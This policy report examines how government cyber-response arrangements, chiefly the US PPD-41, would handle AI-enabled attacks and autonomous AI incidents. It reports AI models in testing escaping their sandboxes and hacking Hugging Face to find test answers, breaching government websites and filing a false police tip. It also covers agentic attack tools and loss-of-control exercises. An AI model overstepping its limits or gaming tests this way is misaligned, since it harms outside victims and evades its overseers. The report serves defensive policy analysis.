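Germany's constitution leaves policing and public safety largely to its 16 states. BSI protects federal networks, supervises critical operators and, since a new law took effect in December 2025, oversees about 29,500 organisations. But if hackers attack a town hall, the state is responsible, and BSI can help only when the state asks. A national centre in Bonn has brought together BSI, the police, the intelligence services and the military since 2011, but each keeps its own powers, so the centre works rather like a permanent coordination group.

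In July 2021 ransomware stopped the district of Anhalt-Bitterfeld from paying social benefits. Its administrator declared a disaster, the first in Germany over a cyberattack, partly because that made it easier to bring in outside help. The BSI sent specialists and the army sent soldiers, but the state of disaster lasted nearly seven months. A badly prepared American county might have taken as long, so the case is better evidence about small local governments than about federalism.

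### The European Union's crisis network

The European Union coordinates 27 countries at three levels, without a central commander. National response teams share technical details through one network. Above them, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, or EU-CyCLONe, connects the officials who manage cyber crises in each country. It began in 2020 and gained a legal basis in 2022. At the top, ministers and ambassadors meet through the Council's general crisis procedure.

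Suppose the spies in the water utility case had entered plants in three European countries. Each national team would deal with its own utilities and share the intruder's addresses with the other teams. Because several countries were affected, crisis officials could then meet through EU-CyCLONe to compare the damage and prepare options for ministers. Each government would still give its own orders, since EU officials could not order a German utility to disconnect its pumps.

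In June 2025 the EU member states adopted a revised blueprint for cyber crises. It sets out who does what from detection to recovery, and calls for joint exercises and secure communication. It is a recommendation and is not legally binding. The US coordination group under PPD-41 has the same weakness because its members keep their own powers, but those agencies all answer to the president.

EU institutions have their own response team, CERT-EU. Citing Politico, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Cyberangriff auf die EU-Kommission* that a cyberattack left European Commission staff unable to see their payslips or claim medical expenses for ten days in autumn 2026. CERT-EU reportedly found that the attackers had used ARTEX, a tool in which AI agents carry out most steps of an intrusion after a person sets the goal.

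### Do any studies measure results?

Most comparisons of national cyber agencies look at how they are designed. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, scores countries partly on whether they have a cyber law, a strategy and a national response team. Its 2024 index put the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Germany in the same top group of 46 countries, so it can't be used to choose between their systems. Sergei Boeke's 2018 article in *Governance* sorts crisis arrangements in the Netherlands, Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic by type of network, but doesn't test which of them limits damage best.

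Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published one of the few measures of a central agency's results. It reported that Britain's share of the world's visible phishing sites fell from 5.1 per cent in June 2016 to 3.1 per cent in November 2017, after it began asking hosting companies to remove them. The centre's work probably contributed to the fall, but it was judging its own programme, and criminals may have moved to hosts in other countries. Phishing sites are also a different problem from a national emergency.

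In January 2025, more than eight years after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre opened, the National Audit Office reported that 58 critical government computer systems had significant gaps in their defences. So a respected central agency had not made its own government's networks safe. GAO keeps finding much the same at American agencies.

A better study would take one incident that hit many countries and compare how long similar organisations in each country were out of action. WannaCry or the CrowdStrike failure would suit such a study, but none appears to exist.

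### The warnings of autumn 2026

The attacks that used AI tools in autumn 2026 allow a rough comparison between countries with and without one central cyber agency, because many governments faced the same software within weeks. People had copied one of these tools, ARTEX, more than 12,000 times by the time its developer closed the project on 8 October, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a Chinese group that used the tool against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October.

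| Country | Arrangement | Public warnings | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | One agency | September, 25 October and 21 November | Decide in advance who may isolate a network |
| Switzerland | One agency | 24 November | Install critical updates on exposed systems within 24 hours |
| Italy | One agency | 24 November | Appeal to chief executives to replace outdated systems |
| Germany | Federal and state bodies | 3 August and 26 November | Prepare for many more attacks if the tools stay cheap |
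| United States | Several agencies | FBI during November, CISA on 1 December | Name people who may start pre-approved containment |

Canada's cyber centre is part of the country's signals intelligence agency, as Britain's is. It gave an early warning, in September, about AI-assisted attacks on industrial control systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), issued on 25 October, covered ARTEX itself. It reported that in some cases the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours, and it advised organisations to practise for incidents that unfold "within hours rather than days".

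Even that bulletin came eight days into the campaign that Cornelißen describes. The group went after 200 organisations in 11 days, so at a steady pace it would already have targeted about 145 of them. The warning could still help everyone the next group targeted.

Switzerland and Italy published on the same day, a month after Canada's bulletin. The Swiss federal cyber office, BACS, reports in *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten* that victims had told it of the country's first confirmed cases only in the preceding days, so it published quickly, judged from the first known victim. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Italy had observed a set of six AI agents break into large numbers of systems within hours. The director of Italy's agency, Andrea Quacivi, told top managers that old, unrepaired technology could prove "fatal", according to Sky TG24's *Attacchi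 hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026).

ntv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026) reported that Germany's BSI and domestic intelligence service jointly warned in August about AI threats in general. In November, BSI president Claudia Plattner spoke of a possible "avalanche of new cyberattacks".

In the United States, the FBI had been warning about ARTEX for weeks before CISA published its guide, Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Having two agencies got a warning out sooner than waiting for CISA would have, but it also meant that victims had to follow both. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI added advice on automatic containment in December.

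These dates don't show that either arrangement leads to earlier warnings. The first and last warnings about ARTEX in the table are only 37 days apart, and countries with a single agency published both early and late. Exposure also varied, as American companies were among the targets of the October campaign, but Germany and Switzerland did not appear in CrowdStrike's report on it.

Agencies everywhere gave nearly the same advice: exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching quickly, requiring a second login check and limiting what each account can do. The agencies were not working independently. Nichols (2026) wrote in *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”* that Canada helped CISA write its guide and that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a joint warning in June. The Swiss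 24-hour deadline was the most concrete instruction and probably the hardest to follow without breaking something.

Canada warned early but was still breached. On 30 November its government confirmed that it had found unauthorised activity on its networks over several weeks (Cornelißen, 2026, *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks*). The intruders had breached NEXCOL, an export permit system (Markovic, 2026, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*). Britain and the European Commission also reported AI-assisted attacks (Slashdot, 2026, *Canada Joins UK, European Commission In Reporting AI-Assisted Cyberattack*, citing The Register). The number of breaches in each country would be a better test than the date of its warnings, but governments have not published comparable figures. Swiss officials reported that every AI-assisted attack they knew of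 had succeeded, but this may only mean that companies don't report failed attacks.

### The case for and against a single agency

The best argument for centralisation is that skilled responders are scarce. Singapore could put more than 100 people on one telecoms intrusion partly because it did not have to gather them from sixteen states. A single agency also gives victims one number to call and the public one voice, which would have helped Washington in November 2026. It also makes clear who can decide, which will matter more if, as the Canadian bulletin warns, decisions soon have to be made in minutes.

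However, when a country relies on a single agency, one failure can affect the whole response. When the Trump administration cut CISA's staff in 2025, the FBI still had its field offices and cyber investigators. If one agency had run the entire response, the same cuts might have damaged all of it. Companies may also hesitate to call an agency that spies, and an agency that can both read foreign communications and enter private networks needs stronger checks than most governments have adopted.

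Speed is a weaker argument for centralisation than it looks. The Slammer worm finished spreading in ten minutes, so even a central agency with full authority would have acted too late. For attacks like that, it matters more whether control-room staff already have permission to disconnect systems, which any of these countries could arrange.

Size explains much of the remaining difference. Singapore has about six million people and a single national water agency, so in the water utility case one phone call would reach every plant in the country. A merged American agency would still have to reach roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of which have no security staff. Ownership matters too. Singapore's state investment company owns about half of Singtel, the largest telecoms operator, so officials there might get cooperation even without their legal powers.

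Australia is probably the most useful model for the United States, because it is also a federation with mostly private infrastructure and it did not merge its agencies. The United States could fairly easily copy the coordinator's public role and the limits on what regulators may do with a victim's information. The power to intervene in a company's own systems would require an act of Congress, which seems unlikely given Congress's record on telephone carriers.

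## Who responded when AI systems attacked real networks?

People chose the targets in the ARTEX attacks that many governments warned about in autumn 2026. In several other attacks that year, AI models that companies were testing broke into outside networks without anyone telling them to. Under PPD-41, the FBI's job is to find whoever is responsible, which makes sense when a person uses an AI tool. When a model acts without direction, the best evidence is in its developer's records, and the developer may not know to look for it.

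### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The hackers got into a small number of their targets.

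Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over ten days it worked out how far the campaign reached, closed the hackers' accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities. The public learned of the campaign roughly two months after Anthropic noticed it. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report left out technical details, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could have searched for.

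A private company detected the hackers, issued much of the warning and carried out the first containment. Unlike any agency, it had a record of the hackers' commands and an account it could close, because they had to log in to its service.

### The ARTEX warnings

By autumn 2026, thousands of people had copied ARTEX, so no single company could switch it off. CISA named four similar agentic attack tools, including Cairn and PentAGI, in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). Recent federal documents call the technology "super intelligence" because, as Skinner explains, an executive order tells agencies to use that term for AI. The term does not mean that these tools are smarter than other AI.

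Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*, covered Google's warning, and Greig described several of the others. In date order, the main American ones were:

| Date in 2026 | Who warned | What the warning added |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November | Microsoft | Criminals were using ARTEX against the financial sector |
| 13 November | FBI | The tool let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once |
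| 16 November | Google | These tools marked an "inflection point" in hacking |
| Late November | Microsoft | Prominent Chinese state-backed groups were using ARTEX |
| Late November | Amazon | Chinese hackers had used Cairn to breach several universities in Asia |
| 1 December | CISA | Attackers had used such tools against federal, state and local governments and critical infrastructure |
| 5 December | FBI | Campaigns since at least October had targeted government and law enforcement |

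Google also saw Cairn in intrusions at American aerospace companies. According to the FBI, attackers began using ARTEX no later than August, at least ten weeks before the bureau issued its first public alert. The bureau may not have known about those early attacks at the time.

CISA was the last of these five organisations to issue its first warning, although it was responding to "numerous" incidents by November. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. CISA's alert was still useful because only CISA could speak for civilian agencies as a whole, whereas companies could describe attacks on their own customers. Its main message was that the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations.

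In the fastest cases Canadian officials described, attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems in less than three hours. Once the 2022 reporting law takes full effect, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident to CISA. A report filed on that timetable can help later victims, but it comes too late to help the company that files it.

Both agencies therefore told organisations to prepare containment in advance. CISA wants them to name people who may carry out steps that managers have already approved and tested. According to Constantin, the FBI wants basic steps, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating machines, to run automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. For an office network the FBI's advice looks better, since three hours can easily pass before anyone wakes up. At the water utility, automatically isolating the billing computers would be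 sensible, but a person should probably decide whether to cut off the chlorine controls.

The FBI also began a 90-day campaign called Countershift to help organisations defend themselves against attackers' AI tools (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). In September, its officials had urged organisations to fix the riskiest flaws continuously instead of patching once a quarter (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). This advice is closer to CISA's role than to the FBI's, but the overlap seems worthwhile because CISA is short of staff.

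### Was there a coordination group?

The government does not appear to have announced a coordination group for the ARTEX attacks, and CISA named no lead agency in its alert. An unannounced group may exist, but if so it has had little visible effect, since the FBI and CISA published separate notices four days apart.

Whether the attacks called for a coordination group depends on whether they were related. PPD-41 lets officials count related incidents together, and attackers had hit the federal government, states and critical infrastructure within weeks. Any two of the agencies involved could have asked for a group. But criminals and Chinese state hackers were using the same tools for their own purposes, and shared tools alone do not make intrusions related. An official could reasonably have treated each intrusion as a separate case below the threshold.

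That reading follows the directive but overlooks that responders all needed the same technical details, the same advice and some idea of which victims to help first, at a time when private response firms were turning people away. A group could have supplied these without proving that one attacker was behind everything.

In practice, the FBI led the public warnings and CISA helped government victims. Nobody seems to have been in charge overall. By 5 December the FBI had not identified any victims, announced any arrests or said who was responsible, so outsiders can't judge how well its investigation was going.

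Some of the responding agencies had been breached themselves. Greig lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, as well as the CIA, the federal courts, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. He does not say how many involved AI tools. But two of PPD-41's three lead agencies were dealing with their own intrusions that autumn, and the directive names no substitute for a lead agency busy repairing its own systems.

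### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got past the limits of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

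| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw a model in training reach the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, made repairs and then resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert |
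| 20 July | OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its part public |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring, which uses AI, flagged the break-in. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of the days it would normally take. They removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement.

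OpenAI noticed much later, after Hugging Face had already contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* recounts that two people told Reuters OpenAI realised on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI gives the date as 20 July. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to have some stolen credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

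OpenAI therefore discovered the break-in either five or nine days after it happened, depending on the account. In both accounts, OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim's announcement or staff.

OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier but failed to act on several warning signs, its own technical report showed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May did not explain its significance to the leaders who handled the July outage. This communication failure happened inside one company, but exercises keep finding the same failure between agencies.

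### What the FBI and CISA did

*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) states that the FBI received Hugging Face's report and declined to comment publicly. It is not publicly known whether FBI agents had begun to trace the attack to OpenAI before the company came forward. OpenAI (2026) did not mention telling any government agency when it first described the incident.

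Neither company's account describes a role for CISA. That may be proper, since CISA helps private companies on request and Hugging Face had hired its own specialists. The incident would also have rated low on PPD-41's severity scale. The AI models reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or software on its site. If they had, many developers might have downloaded the altered versions, much as SolarWinds' customers installed a back door, and the case for a coordination group would have been strong.

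Investigators normally attribute an attack by combining evidence from victims with intelligence from abroad. In this case, Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it, but the information identifying the model behind the agent was in OpenAI's logs. Hugging Face did not need to identify the model to remove the intruder.

Hugging Face needed AI tools to analyse the attacker's commands, but when its staff sent the commands to commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee raised this problem with OpenAI in a letter of 31 July, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access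 through a programme for trusted defenders. AI companies and CISA could agree on a list of trusted defenders before the next attack, which would cost very little.

### Other victims heard later

An executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm, confirmed that OpenAI's models had broken into a Modal customer's systems as well as Hugging Face's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests. It said it would notify the services' owners directly.

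OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites in June, including a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, but did not access individuals' medical records. OpenAI discovered the breaches in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack, and told the Australian authorities in September through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

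OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and in early October it disclosed a hack of another Australian agency (ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026)). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials in Canberra were also responsible for some of the delay. Australia had a National Cyber Security Coordinator, but OpenAI's message still did not reach the right person quickly.

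### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that the systems were real. British government testers reported a separate case, one of the few in which a public body found the problem.

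Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. It is less clear who first noticed those intrusions or how soon the victims learned of them. No action by the FBI or CISA over the Anthropic, Meta or Google cases is publicly known.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to find the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled no detective. Anthropic made the case public on 9 October along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by federal agencies. It called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access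 for its internal evaluations.

A false tip sent through a public form might count as a cyber incident under PPD-41 because it threatens the integrity of police data. But it isn't really a break-in, and neither the FBI nor CISA would normally respond to such a tip. The police department could not have investigated it as an AI incident because it had no way of knowing that an AI system had written the tip.

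| Incident | Who discovered it | Who told the authorities | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told the FBI | Five days at most |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI told the Australian government | Almost three months |
| Philadelphia police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic told the police | About two months |

The authorities heard fastest when the victim noticed for itself. Where only the developer could have known, they waited for months.

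### Could anyone be charged?

The FBI investigates crimes, and an attack that nobody directed is probably not one. Under the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No employee of OpenAI or Anthropic told a model to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the current law.

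Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that accounts of the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, argued that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim it did not know what its models might do. That argument seems stronger in a civil suit over carelessness than in a criminal case, because knowing that a model might break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is doing so. Johnson's sources also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat such hacks as an unfair business practice.

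The legal doubt could eventually limit the FBI's investigation. Agents generally need a judge to find probable cause of a crime before they can get a developer's logs without its consent. They could probably show this early on, because the attack would look like any other. Once they learned that no person had intended it, they would depend more on the developer's cooperation.

Elected officials pursued OpenAI more openly than the FBI or CISA did. On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models' risks (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)). Van Hollen's request suggests that the agencies did not have this information.

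### Voluntary practices for rogue agents

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, published guidance on incidents in which an AI agent goes rogue. The guidance lists ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

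The guidance fills a gap left by CISA's 2025 playbook on AI incidents, which mostly treated AI systems as targets of attack. But all ten practices are voluntary, and the slow notices to Australia and Philadelphia suggest that a firm duty would help most with reporting. The 2022 reporting law may not create that duty for the owner of an AI system that causes an incident, because it requires the organisation that suffers the incident to report it. The FBI, which Hugging Face chose to call, was not among the three agencies.

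### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, on 4 October. The force works on AI policy and security and does not include CISA. Its role in responding to a live incident is unclear.

PPD-41 predates the force and does not make it a member of the Cyber Response Group, though Clayton can attend as Director of National Intelligence. There is no public sign that the force can give orders to the FBI or CISA, or make an AI company shut down a model. This lack of authority would matter little if the force only develops policy, but an AI company that finds its model in someone else's network may well call the White House first. The force would then have to bring in the FBI to investigate and CISA to help the victim.

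## Could these arrangements contain an autonomous AI system?

The FBI and CISA could probably investigate an autonomous AI incident and help its victims recover. Stopping the AI system itself would be harder, because PPD-41 gives no agency the job of dealing with the company that built it, and no agency has a clear legal power to make that company switch it off. Informal contact and voluntary cooperation might be enough if the system spread slowly, but if it spread within hours, the outcome would depend mostly on whether the developer noticed.

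### A Saturday morning under PPD-41

Suppose a company called Alder sells an AI agent that keeps customers' servers running. The agent's software runs on the customers' machines, but the model that makes its decisions runs in Alder's data centre. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday, one customer's agent runs short of computing capacity. Without anyone telling it to, the agent finds a supplier's password in an old file, logs in to the supplier's cloud account and starts copies of itself there, which look for more accounts. By 8 a.m. the copies are running at 30 organisations. Six of these are water utilities, where the copies have crowded out the software that controls chlorine dosing, so staff are adjusting the chlorine by hand.

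PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident easily covers this case because it does not require an attacker. Thirty related intrusions that affect drinking water would probably reach level 3, but officials would first have to see that they are related. Each victim can see a stolen password and an unfamiliar program. The program sends messages to Alder, but a responder may not find that odd because thousands of legitimate customers' machines do the same. Anyone at Alder who checked its records could see the connection within minutes.

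The FBI would lead threat response. CISA has compared its own responders to firefighters and law enforcement agencies to the police, who "identify and catch the criminal that set the fire". Here there is no criminal to catch. FBI agents could still link the intrusions and look for ways to disrupt them. But PPD-41 describes an investigation at the victim's site, while the best evidence is at Alder. If Alder refused to share its records, agents would find it harder to get a court order once it became clear that nobody had intended a crime.

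CISA would lead asset response, which for a private company starts with a request for help. Most of the 30 victims have not noticed anything by 8 a.m. CISA could tell those that call how to remove the copies, but new ones might arrive through another organisation's account. CISA would probably help most by warning everyone else.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead intelligence support, which under PPD-41 includes finding ways to weaken an "adversary". If no foreign government had tampered with the agent, analysts would have little to do, as with the CrowdStrike failure.

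None of these three jobs covers Alder. PPD-41's remaining line of effort covers federal agencies that are victims. CISA kept the same four lines in its draft revision of the national response plan. A coordination group may include private firms, so its members could invite Alder, but no agency has a duty to call the company, which would also be free to decline.

Under the Obama administration's directive, a cyber incident may also include a weakness in "internal controls" that a "threat source" could exploit. Alder's failure to limit its agent might have qualified as one before the first break-in, but only if an AI agent counts as a threat source. The directive does not define that term.

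### How far behind would the agencies be?

The fastest AI-assisted attackers have broken into a target's cloud systems in under three hours, and the Chinese group that used ARTEX in October 2026 went after about 18 organisations a day. This table applies the group's pace to response times from earlier incidents:

| Response | Time it took | Organisations the group would have targeted meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
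| CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, 2024 | 78 minutes | 1 |
| Anthropic took two models offline after a federal order, 2026 | Less than half a day | 9 at most |
| Civilian agencies' deadline to disconnect Orion, 2020 | About a day | 18 |
| Officials blamed Iran for the emails to voters, 2020 | A little over a day | About 20 |
| Deadline for reports to CISA under the 2022 law, not yet in force | 72 hours | 55 |
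| Coordination group for SolarWinds, 2020 | Three days after CISA's directive | 55 |
| OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Five or nine days | About 90 or 160 |
| Coordination group for Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Within ten days | Up to 180 |
| FBI announced the removal of web shells from Exchange servers, 2021 | Six weeks | About 760 |
| Coordination group for Salt Typhoon, 2024 | At least three months | 1,600 or more |

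These figures are only a rough guide. The group did not get into every organisation it targeted, and no attacker keeps a constant pace for months. People directed those attacks, and an autonomous system might move more slowly or much faster. Agencies also start work without waiting for a coordination group.

Still, in the three quickest responses, organisations switched off or withdrew something they already controlled. Alder could contain the copies in the same way if its staff noticed them, because they can do little without Alder's model.

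### RAND's simulated cabinet

RAND has tested how senior officials might handle a much worse incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which can order a coordination group under PPD-41, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

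In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

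The main finding was that players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed, and that many of the best options excluded one another. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks, which a president could hardly request while mobilising against China.

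Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines, but they judged the government's ability to do so to be poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible.

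They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis. There may be someone in the Chinese government to talk to. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, but this does not show that Chinese officials have a plan for stopping such an incident.

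The exercise is good evidence of what senior people would ask for, but weaker evidence of how a response would go. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. In one run, only one of the 12 players had been an official. Players also received the answer from the script after a week, but real investigators may not find it that quickly. Since all the players sat on the same committee, nobody played the AI's developer, a water utility or the CISA team trying to reach them.

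Attribution also matters less outside the White House. The mutually exclusive choices were mostly diplomatic and military. An engineer isolating a data centre would take much the same steps whether the attacker was a Chinese unit or a malfunctioning AI agent.

### When does it become an emergency?

Officials need a way to decide when an AI malfunction has become a national problem. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

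RAND's European exercises suggest that a lack of agreed thresholds slows the response to an incident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on what FlowGPT's developer chose to tell them, although their own government had funded it.

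In the second turn, a model with similar abilities became available for anyone to download, so pressure on one developer no longer helped. The scenario involved people misusing AI, so it offers little evidence of how officials would handle a system acting on its own. But they would probably depend at least as heavily on the developer's account in that case.

Researchers have proposed scales that officials could adapt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs up to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. The scale counts incidents in "production", meaning ordinary use, but most of the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. Officials who applied the scale literally might therefore rate those break-ins too low.

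In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends responding to accidents with circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like trading halts on stock exchanges. If an AI system is deliberately working against human control, he recommends that officials escalate step by step, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, cutting the power.

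Alder's agent looks like an accident, so a circuit-breaker would suit it. If the copies began hiding from the people removing them, the incident would start to look less like an accident, but nobody could be sure in the first hour. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor, which favours starting with measures that are easy to reverse. He also warns that a system may leave dormant copies behind, so lifting containment too early could let the incident start again.

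He accepts that his most extreme measures, such as cutting power, could endanger people on life support, and he reserves them for preventing an existential catastrophe. But officials seem unlikely to have enough evidence to be confident that they faced one. His framework also covers only catastrophic incidents, and none of the 2026 break-ins came close to being one.

### Who could order a shutdown?

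An owner can always turn off its own machines. Federal officials have much less power over machines they don't own:

| What would have to stop | Who can order it today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian federal network | CISA, by emergency directive | Does not reach states or companies |
| Parts of the power grid | The Energy Secretary, after the president declares a grid emergency | For cyber incidents, the law requires a "malicious act", which an accident may not be |
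| A company's network or data centre | Its owner | Agencies generally need a court order for particular machines |
| A model that its developer hosts | The developer, though the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access | No general federal power to stop it |
| A model that anyone can download | Whoever is running each copy | Nobody can recall the copies |

Emergency laws might fill some of the gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's 2016 national response plan lists the Defense Production Act and Section 706 of the Communications Act among the government's legal authorities. Section 706 lets the president close wired communications facilities, but only during a war or the threat of one.

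LawAI's 2024 legal memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* rated the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as promising tools for overseeing AI. It rated another part of Section 706, which covers radio equipment, as less promising, and concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would fit Alder poorly because it requires a threat that comes largely from abroad.

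The government has forced AI models offline once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented because of the letter's unusual legal form. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic received the order on a Friday afternoon and took both models offline the same day.

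This was quick, but partly by accident. Officials had restricted foreign users, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A developer that could check might have kept serving Americans. Such a letter also probably would not stop a model being tested inside a company, unless foreign staff were working on it.

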